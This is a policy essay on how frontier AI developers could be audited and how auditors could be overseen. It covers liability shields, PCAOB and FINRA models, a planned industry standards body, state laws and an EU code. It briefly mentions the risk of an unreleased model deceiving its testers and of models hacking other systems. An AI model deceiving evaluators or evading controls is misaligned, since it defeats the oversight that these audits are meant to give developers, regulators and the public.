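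**Business customers** want to avoid both accidents and blame. A hospital, for example, can't investigate a frontier model itself, and courts haven't settled how much care a company must take when it uses one. If something goes wrong, the hospital could point to an independent audit as evidence that it acted reasonably. A customer that mainly wants this protection may not care how thorough the audit was if a court will accept it. Courts could change that by considering the quality of an audit and not just whether one took place.

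Investors need to know about a developer's hidden problems before they buy shares, and an audit could save each of them from investigating alone. Once they own shares, however, they lose money if a damning report becomes public. Prospective investors are therefore likely to press harder for a strict audit than existing shareholders, and a developer is most likely to listen when it needs to raise money.

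### Legal protection for audited developers

Short of a mandate, the strongest incentive a government could offer developers is protection from lawsuits. California considered this in 2025 in the original version of SB 813, which The Dispatch described as the first bill to propose private governance of AI. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Developers could have used a valid certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless they had committed intentional misconduct. Lawyers at Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

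Supporters of such a shield have a good case. A developer doesn't know what a court will consider reasonable care, so it could spend heavily on safety and still lose a lawsuit. With certification, it would know in advance what it has to do. The shield would also give developers that don't care about government contracts or business customers a reason to be audited, and they would pay for the audits themselves. And it might improve safety sooner than lawsuits do, because a certifier acts before anyone gets hurt.

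An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) set out the case against immunity from liability, which would remove a reason for companies to be careful and leave injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. The analysis also criticised the bill for setting no threshold for certifiers' independence from the AI industry and for having them audit their own independence. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify as certifiers and counted itself among them. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and a group representing consumers' lawyers opposed the bill.

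A liability shield can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. Suppose, for example, that a developer has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, for which it would have to pay. A $5 million precaution would cut that chance to 8%, saving an expected $10 million in damages, so the developer takes it. If a certificate blocks the claims, the precaution no longer saves the developer anything in damages, and it will take the precaution only if the certifier requires it. The developer can therefore skip any precaution the certifier overlooks.

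The same certificate is worth up to $50 million to the developer, even if the audit behind it was superficial. A certifier that refuses to issue it can expect to lose the client, and perhaps others, so L rises. A shield may also lower q. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, which is one way outsiders learn what an auditor missed. If a certificate ends most lawsuits early, fewer documents will come out. The original bill did let the attorney general withdraw a certifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm, which would have raised D. But the attorney general would have had to find out what, if anything, the certifier had done wrong, with little help from the courts.

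Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers not to decide too early who judges whether a company is making a good-faith effort. By July 2026, the bill's main provisions no longer included the legal shield and instead set up a commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026).

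A draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would require audits of leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze would protect developers from new state rules whether or not their audits went well, so it would give them no reason to want a good auditor. The CLAIM Act, described in Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This would probably increase demand for audits even if developers got no legal protection in return, because they and their insurers would have more to lose from an undiscovered problem.

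A narrower liability shield is easier to defend. Brundage and colleagues take no firm position on shields, but think the case is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented, even by following best practices. They warn that granting a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. A court could also treat a rigorous audit as evidence of reasonable care. The injured person could challenge that evidence by showing that the audit was poor or that the developer had ignored its findings. The developer would still benefit from a good audit, but would benefit much less from a lenient one, because the injured person's lawyers would look for its flaws.

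## Who checks the auditors

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an auditor did its work well, so several industries have an oversight body that sets rules for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Frontier AI doesn't have one yet.

### Four tools

The simplest tool is registration, in which auditors join an official list and disclose details such as their owners, clients and past penalties. This lets the authority spot an undeclared tie, or a banned firm that has come back under a new name, but it does not show whether the audits are good.

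To accredit an auditor, an authority examines its staff, procedures and independence before recognising it as competent. If auditors can't legally work without accreditation, it amounts to a licence. Accreditation can expose a firm that lacks the necessary skills or has no rules on conflicts of interest, but it can't show what the firm does once it has a client. TÜV Rheinland was accredited when it missed the breast implant fraud, and the Gujarat firms that filed false pollution reports had certificates.

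After an audit is finished, inspectors read the auditor's files and ask the team to justify its conclusions. They can find a test that the team skipped, a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, or a finding that is in the notes but missing from the report. But they may miss an invented test result, because it can look the same as a real one on paper.

To catch invented results, someone has to repeat the test, as engineers did in Gujarat. A second team can also find problems that the first honestly missed. It needs the same access as the first team, or their results may differ only because one team saw more. An AI developer also has to keep a copy of the model and its safeguards as they were during the first audit. Even then, the second team will miss whatever current tests can't detect.

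Repeating a whole AAL-2 audit would cost another $1 million or more, so an oversight body might repeat only part of it. If an auditor ran 50 tests and invented five of the results, a second team that repeated ten randomly chosen tests would have a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. If the auditor invented only one result, the chance would be 20%.

An honest auditor can miss a problem that a second team finds, so a new finding doesn't prove that the first auditor was dishonest. Suppose two auditors each find 90% of serious problems, but one reports 90% of what it finds and the other reports only half. As before, 30% of their clients have a serious problem. If a second team also finds 90% of serious problems, reports them all, and its misses are unrelated to the auditors' misses, it would contradict about 7% of the first auditor's clean reports and 17% of the second's. After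 repeating six of each auditor's clean audits, the team would have a 68% chance of contradicting the less honest auditor at least once, and a 34% chance of contradicting the more honest one.

When a repeat audit contradicts the first, inspecting the first auditor's files helps explain why. If the notes include the finding that the repeat audit turned up, the first auditor left it out of the report. If the notes don't mention it, the auditor either missed it or never looked. Repeat audits and inspections therefore work better together than alone.

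### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

Until 2002, American accounting firms policed themselves through peer review, in which one firm checked another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and passed it, and Andersen published the result a few weeks after Enron went bankrupt. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on the accounting firms it inspects.

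Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. This threshold reflects a firm's size, not the quality of its work. Tanyi and Litt (2016), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, found no difference in how common misstatements were among clients of firms above and below the threshold before inspections began.

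Inspectors choose which audits to examine, mostly those where they think an error is most likely, plus some at random. The firm has no say in the selection. Inspectors concentrate on a few difficult parts of each audit, such as how the auditor checked the client's revenue, rather than going through the whole audit again. They read the working papers, interview the team and put each suspected failing to the firm in writing. The firm can reply, and it later comments on a draft of the report.

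The PCAOB's published report lists an audit firm's deficiencies without naming the clients. In the most serious cases, the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB publishes its criticism of the firm's general quality control only if the firm hasn't dealt with it within a year. This rule gives firms a good reason to fix their problems quickly, and an AI oversight body could easily copy it.

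In a separate disciplinary process, the PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individuals or revoke the firm's registration, which stops it from auditing listed companies. PKF HK, a Hong Kong firm, lost its registration in January 2016 after the board accused it of failing to cooperate with an investigation, according to Compliance Week's *All PCAOB articles*. In 2024 KPMG's Dutch firm paid a record $25 million PCAOB fine for widespread cheating in internal training exams.

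Inspections work only if auditors can't predict them. KPMG had hired people from the PCAOB, and some of them had obtained lists of the audits that inspectors were going to examine. KPMG staff then went back and improved the paperwork for those audits. Both organizations dismissed staff over the leak in 2017, and KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. In the example of the 50 tests, an auditor who knew which ten the second team would repeat could safely invent results for the other 40.

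### Do inspections improve audits?

The best evidence comes from countries that refused inspections. When a foreign company lists its shares in the United States, its local auditor has to register with the PCAOB. At the end of 2012, 911 foreign audit firms were registered, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*. But China and some European countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms on their territory, citing legal conflicts and sovereignty.

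Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals as a natural experiment. Before the inspection programme, auditors in the two groups of countries showed no observable difference. Afterwards, auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive the year (a "going concern" opinion) and reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their reported profits. The improvement appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

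This is a good design, since a government's dispute with the United States has little to do with how careful an auditor is. The countries may still have diverged in other ways over the period. One of the three measures, going concern opinions, is also questionable. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared common measures with the PCAOB's inspection results and found that audits with going concern opinions were more likely to have deficiencies. Some auditors may issue the warning to protect themselves when they haven't done enough work. The other two measures don't have this problem.

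*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm then issued more unfavourable opinions on those controls. It also issued more of these opinions to clients whose accounts really were wrong, so it wasn't just being harsher with everyone. Fees rose too, probably because better work costs more.

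Critics have a point about what the deficiencies measure. None of those in DeFond and Lennox's sample showed that the auditor had failed to identify or report an existing weakness. They showed that the auditor had skipped or done badly a test that might have found one, or had misjudged how serious a weakness was. Deficiency rates also overstate how common poor work is, because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, and Compliance Week reported a figure of 42% for large firms' audits outside the United States some years earlier. Auditors say that their clients take little interest in the inspection reports.

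Judging the process does have one great advantage, which is that nobody has to wait for a disaster. An inspector can penalise an auditor for skipping work even if the client turns out to have had no problem. Let s be the chance that an inspector catches the skipped work, and F the penalty for it. The condition for careful work to pay then becomes

p · d · (q · D − L) + s · F > c

Inspections can deter auditors from skipping work even when they are too small for lawsuits to deter them. In the earlier example, careful work cost an extra $1 million but was worth only $0.5 million to the auditor. Closing this gap by punishing missed problems alone required a penalty of about $67 million. If inspectors catch skipped work half the time, a fine of just over $1 million is enough. For the small evaluator with only $5 million to lose, the gap was $100,000, and a fine of a little over $200,000 would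 close it.

Auditors may start working to satisfy the inspector. If a fine depends on what is in the audit file, their easiest response may be to add paperwork rather than improve the audit. Having a second team repeat a few tests guards against this, because extra paperwork won't change what that team finds.

### Putting a name on the report

A cheaper way to make auditors careful is to have the person in charge of the audit sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. Britain has required this of lead partners for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008.

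In a 2013 paper, the accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared British companies before and after the change. Afterwards, companies' profits contained fewer suspicious adjustments, and fewer companies narrowly beat a profit target. Auditors qualified their opinions more often, and investors seemed to put more trust in reported earnings. Audit fees also rose. The financial crisis hit in the same period and could have made any auditor more cautious, but comparisons with companies in other countries gave broadly similar results.

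Later evidence is less encouraging. A study of the Netherlands, which introduced a signature requirement in 2006, found no clear improvement in audit quality. In 2017 the United States adopted a weaker rule, which has firms name the lead partner in a separate public form, and one of the first careful comparisons found no improvement there either. The British result may be partly due to its timing, or partners may feel differently about signing a document than about appearing in a database.

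Having the lead auditor sign an AI audit would take almost no effort, so even a small benefit would justify it. The signatures would also create a record of who led which audit, which future employers or clients could look up. Some people who audit dangerous capabilities may have good reason to stay anonymous, and they could sign a version that only the oversight body sees.

### An auditor of auditors for AI

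Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, which would give them legitimacy. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation or hold it to account in other ways, and it would have to keep up with the private sector. They also want the evaluation field to start an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements. A firm might qualify to lead an AAL-1 audit but not an AAL-2 one, and have an endorsement in biology but not in computer security.

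The first recommendation, which requires no new law, is for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of how many audits are taking place and how good they are, with the results made public. This seems the right place to begin, because sensible accreditation depends on knowing what distinguishes good auditors.

The PCAOB inspects a sample of audits, but an AI oversight body could inspect every one, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The PCAOB often publishes its findings a year or more after an audit, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model, so an AI inspector would need to report within weeks or work alongside the audit. The body would also be hard to staff. Hiring 15 technical inspectors from a pool of 300 specialists would take 5% of the pool, and many of the 15 would come from the auditors the body was meant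 to inspect.

An oversight body that inspects auditors' files would hold copies of the developers' most sensitive secrets. Inspectors could instead read the files at the auditor's or developer's office, but developers will still see the body as one more place from which secrets might leak. Every audit contract would need a clause giving the oversight body access, since an auditor can't show an inspector what its client has forbidden it to share.

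### Agency, PCAOB or FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different model on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in their response that FINRA is the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which the industry funds and the SEC supervises.

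Under the plan, industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own secret ones so that developers couldn't train for them.

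The body would "promote an ecosystem of third-party auditors" to help with its assessments, but their role would be small. It would mainly examine models itself, and the plan doesn't explain who would check its work. If it also oversaw private auditors, it would be judging organizations that both compete with it and help it.

A more basic problem with the FINRA model is that FINRA oversees brokers, who correspond to AI developers in this comparison, whereas the PCAOB oversees auditors. If a FINRA for AI accredited auditors, the audited companies would decide together who may audit them, as if listed companies ran the PCAOB. The table compares the options, including the body that three developers are now planning.

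| | Government agency | PCAOB-style body | FINRA-style body | The developers' current plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or a levy | A compulsory levy on companies that need audits | Member companies | Probably the member companies |
| Who has the last word on its rules | The government | A government regulator | A government regulator | The body itself |
| Strongest sanction | Loss of a legal licence | Loss of registration | Expulsion, which ends a broker's business | Not yet decided |
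| Main danger | Political pressure, slow hiring | Political pressure, close ties to auditors | Leniency towards members | Leniency, with nobody to correct it |

FINRA has real power because brokers generally can't deal with the public unless they belong to it. Yet FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Most of the fraud took place in an investment business outside FINRA's remit, which partly explains the failure.

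An American version for AI would probably need a new law, because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them (Fortune, 2026). The SEC's expertise is in areas such as regulating brokers, and it knows very little about neural networks.

A PCAOB-style body looks like the best of these for overseeing auditors. It can pay more than a ministry, its money doesn't come from the firms it inspects, and a public authority is accountable for its rules. Where the evidence is classified, a government agency may have to do the work instead. The FINRA model is better suited to getting developers to agree on common tests and incident reports, where the companies' knowledge is valuable and their influence does less harm.

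### How far the industry talks have got

The heads of the leading developers broadly agree with Hassabis. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis favoured bodies that set standards, certify compliance and can limit access to systems that are too dangerous. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already holding talks when Amodei publicly called for shared testing and auditing in September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

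Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

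*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary by 李, reports that the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government stepped in any further. It also says the working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's own testers. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, according to the summary, and some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers.

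SAFA may not exist by 31 December, the White House accord's deadline, so the six companies in the accord will probably choose their first auditors before anyone has certified one. Once SAFA is running, it will find it hard to reject an auditor that its own founders have just hired.

Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models before release, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies taking part (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the skills to do this, and some would be keen to find flaws. But each would know that its own model would be tested in turn, so it might go easy on the others. Deloitte and Andersen were in much the same position.

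### Capture, old rules and closed doors

An oversight body is captured when it serves the people it should be watching. This could easily happen to SAFA because the field is small. According to 李, its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though some of the candidates had not been approached. Both know the subject extremely well, but SAFA might have to certify METR as an auditor, and it would oversee OpenAI's auditors. Advisers with such ties could help write the standards but stay out of all decisions about particular auditors.

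The usual protections are a board with a majority from outside the industry, funding from a compulsory levy rather than voluntary contributions, and a waiting period before inspectors can join a firm they have inspected. The KPMG leak suggests that the waiting period matters more than it may seem.

Governments can capture an oversight body too. The SEC has installed a new PCAOB chair after each of the last three changes of president. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the idea. An AI oversight body with a similar structure could lose its leaders for embarrassing a company that the White House favoured. Fixed, overlapping terms for its leaders and a budget that doesn't need yearly approval would help protect it, but the legislature that created it could still close it.

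Rules can also outlive their usefulness. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards as a stopgap, and some were still in force two decades later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that, with AI, acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Hassabis's quarterly updates would suit technical tests, but rules on independence and record-keeping age much more slowly and could stay the same for years. If every technical requirement had an expiry date, the body would have to justify it again or let it lapse.

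Accreditation can protect established auditors from competition. Suppose it costs a firm $200,000 in staff time and paperwork. That is $10,000 per client for a firm with 20 clients, but a fifth of the fee for a newcomer with a single $1 million audit. Requiring experience is worse, because a rule that lead auditors must have done three frontier audits would exclude nearly everyone, and the few who qualified could set their own prices. Provisional accreditation would let a new firm lead a small audit under close inspection and earn full status if the work was good. Specialty endorsements also make entry easier, since three excellent biologists could qualify without hiring a governance team.

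Checking auditors does little good if a failed audit has no consequences. An oversight body can make sure that an auditor's warning is sound, but someone else has to make the developer act on it. Miranda Bogen of CDT told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find.

### Credentials that already exist

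Some auditors already have some kind of certificate. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, recently announced a joint offering with the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI systems. Desai says it pairs SOC 2 security examinations with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests. Accountants bring their practices for gathering evidence and staying independent, and the retesting keeps results more current than most schemes do.

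AIUC's certificate is a sensible product for a business that wants to buy a customer service agent. It wouldn't show whether a frontier developer's unreleased model is deceiving its testers, whether a state could steal the weights, or whether managers overruled the safety team before a launch. SOC 2 gives the audited company a lot of freedom to define the controls that the accountant checks. AIUC has a commercial interest in the certificate, although an insurer that pays for accidents has some reason to keep it accurate.

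International standards bodies have created a second system for checking auditors. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against it. CEPA notes that ISO leaves inspection to private certification bodies. National accreditation bodies already check these certifiers.

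Certification under the standard covers a developer's management system. A developer could follow every documented procedure and still release a dangerous model, because the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be. Certifiers can also be accredited without any particular skill in drawing out a model's hidden abilities. The layered system, in which certifiers are themselves accredited, is worth copying for frontier AI, but with much more demanding technical requirements.

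Britain has gone furthest in considering how to accredit AI auditors. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies' AI management systems, its first accreditation of this kind. In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the government considered accrediting assurance firms more generally but judged it too early, since there were few agreed standards to check them against. It preferred to start by certifying individual professionals, and promised £11 million for research on new assurance methods. Certifying individuals makes sense in a field where experts often change employers, but a certified expert would still work for a firm that depends on its client's fees.

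## What laws and agreements require

Illinois is the first American state to require third-party audits of frontier developers, but the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028. California and New York regulate the same companies but don't require them to hire an auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The table shows where the main measures stand in early December 2026.

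| Measure | Status | Main dates | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, every year |
| California SB 53 | Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | California statutes normally take effect the following 1 January | No, but they set rules for auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Law | In force 1 January 2027 | No |
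| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | A licensing bill could follow in early 2027 | No, only a study of licensing |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to a binding law | Published July 2025; fines under the law possible since August 2026 | Outside tests of some models, with exceptions |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors hired by 31 December | Promised, but not legally required |

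### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up below the revenue threshold could therefore train a very powerful model without having to be audited.

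From 1 January 2028, each large developer must retain a third-party auditor every year. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to retain one. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

**The criteria** come from section 10 of the act, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon that a model helped to build. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. Section 10 also requires a public report with each new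 model and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, so if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire can't audit Anthropic, though it could audit OpenAI. It is less clear whether a consulting contract or free use of a developer's models counts. The act doesn't bar auditors who recently worked for the developer or are about to join it, and it doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The report only has to list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

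These safeguards are weaker in some ways than Gujarat's old rules. Gujarat certified auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, neither of which Illinois does, yet auditors there still filed false reports. However, Gujarat's auditors charged little and were not well known, whereas journalists will read an auditor's report on OpenAI or Google.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for accountants but mostly not for AI auditors, so the auditor and its client will have to decide what a rigorous audit involves. Latham & Watkins expects the rules to considerably reduce the number of candidates at first.

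**Access** extends to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. "Materials" could be read broadly to include models, but hardly staff, and the act doesn't mention interviews. It also doesn't appoint anyone to settle disputes about what is necessary. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes can't show an inspector or a second auditor how it reached its conclusions.

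The act's rules on publication are its best feature. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer in Illinois therefore can't suppress a bad report, which it could do under a contract that lets it approve publication.

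The developer can still soften an audit report, because it writes the summary and makes the redactions, though it must describe and justify the redactions. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. State officials can ask for the report, but the act guarantees them only a redacted version.

Nobody licenses or inspects the auditors, and the act has no penalty for a careless auditor. A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An AAL-2 audit could easily cost more than the first fine, so a developer might save money by skipping the audit and paying the fine, and embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

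The attorney general could eventually use the incident reports to help judge auditors, by checking whether a developer had a clean audit shortly before an incident. But three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve actual harm, so there should be few reports. Outsiders won't be able to make this check, because the state's yearly summaries, due from 2029, will be anonymised.

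Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger protection for whistleblowers among the act's distinctive features. The protection covers employees who work on safety risks but doesn't mention outside auditors. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and finds something alarming mid-audit gets no clear right to warn the state.

### California, New York and Virginia

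The California, New York and Illinois laws share a basic template, but the two older laws, California's and New York's, rely on developers' own disclosures. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. In its report on a new model, the developer must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could lawfully state that they were not involved at all. Legislators removed an audit requirement from the bill before they passed it in 2025.

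According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 lets AI companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise. The companies must disclose evidence about those practices, which government bodies can then check and which should help legislators write better rules later. This is a reasonable way to start, but a government can check little if it has few experts and sees mainly what companies choose to write down. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen the field of outside assessment.

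Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026 that deal with auditors rather than developers. (The coalition is an advocacy group, and its experts testified at hearings on both.) SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

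Illinois will require audits without requiring the auditors to be registered. California will have a registry of auditors, but no developer will have to use them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so auditors who visit them to do an Illinois audit may have to join the California registry.

The reach of AB 1405 will depend on what counts as an AI audit. A broad definition could stop a university researcher from publishing tests of a chatbot without registering first, while a narrow one could let a firm avoid registration by calling its work an evaluation. The state might eventually be able to assess registered auditors against the standards written under SB 813.

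Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend legislation. If the commission works quickly, legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. A licence would probably require more of auditors than California's registry does.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, requires a framework, public reports and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours, but no audit. Its maximum fines are the same as those in Illinois. Large developers must register with the state and renew their registration every two years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience working with outside examiners than most state agencies.

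### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

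Signatories to the safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. This testing is narrower than the Illinois audit because it covers a model and not the company's internal controls. But it happens around the release of a model instead of once a year, which suits the pace of the technology better.

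The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the developer has tried and failed to find anyone qualified. It has to start looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

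With so few auditors available, some exception of this kind is hard to avoid. Otherwise a developer might have to delay a harmless product for months or hire someone unqualified. But the developer runs the search, so it could offer a low fee, a short deadline and strict confidentiality terms, then truthfully report that nobody suitable had applied. It also decides how much the missing evaluation should count against the model, and a company that wants to launch soon will probably give it little weight.

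The code requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators and the reasons for choosing those evaluators, or a justification for not using any. The office could compare these explanations and notice if one company kept failing to find evaluators while its competitors succeeded, but the public may see only a summary.

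The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it lacks information or suspects a systemic risk. It could therefore backcheck an evaluator's work by repeating a test the evaluator had already run. None of the American measures gives a public body this power.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

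1. internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This structure is sensible, and large banks have something similar, but the accord requires little of the third layer. According to the passage quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". As Desai pointed out, the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means. Because it allows an "evaluator"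 instead of an auditor, a company may be able to meet the commitment with a narrow technical test. Each company also decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor's report goes to the board, which makes no commitment to publish it.

On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. (The list names SpaceX in place of xAI.)

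The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will check. This could help if the auditors expose gaps in the standards early. But an auditor could also sign a contract without knowing what it has agreed to examine, or end up assessing rules it helped to write.

The accord sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a small task with no end date, and still have kept its promises on external auditing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Trump called it morally binding.

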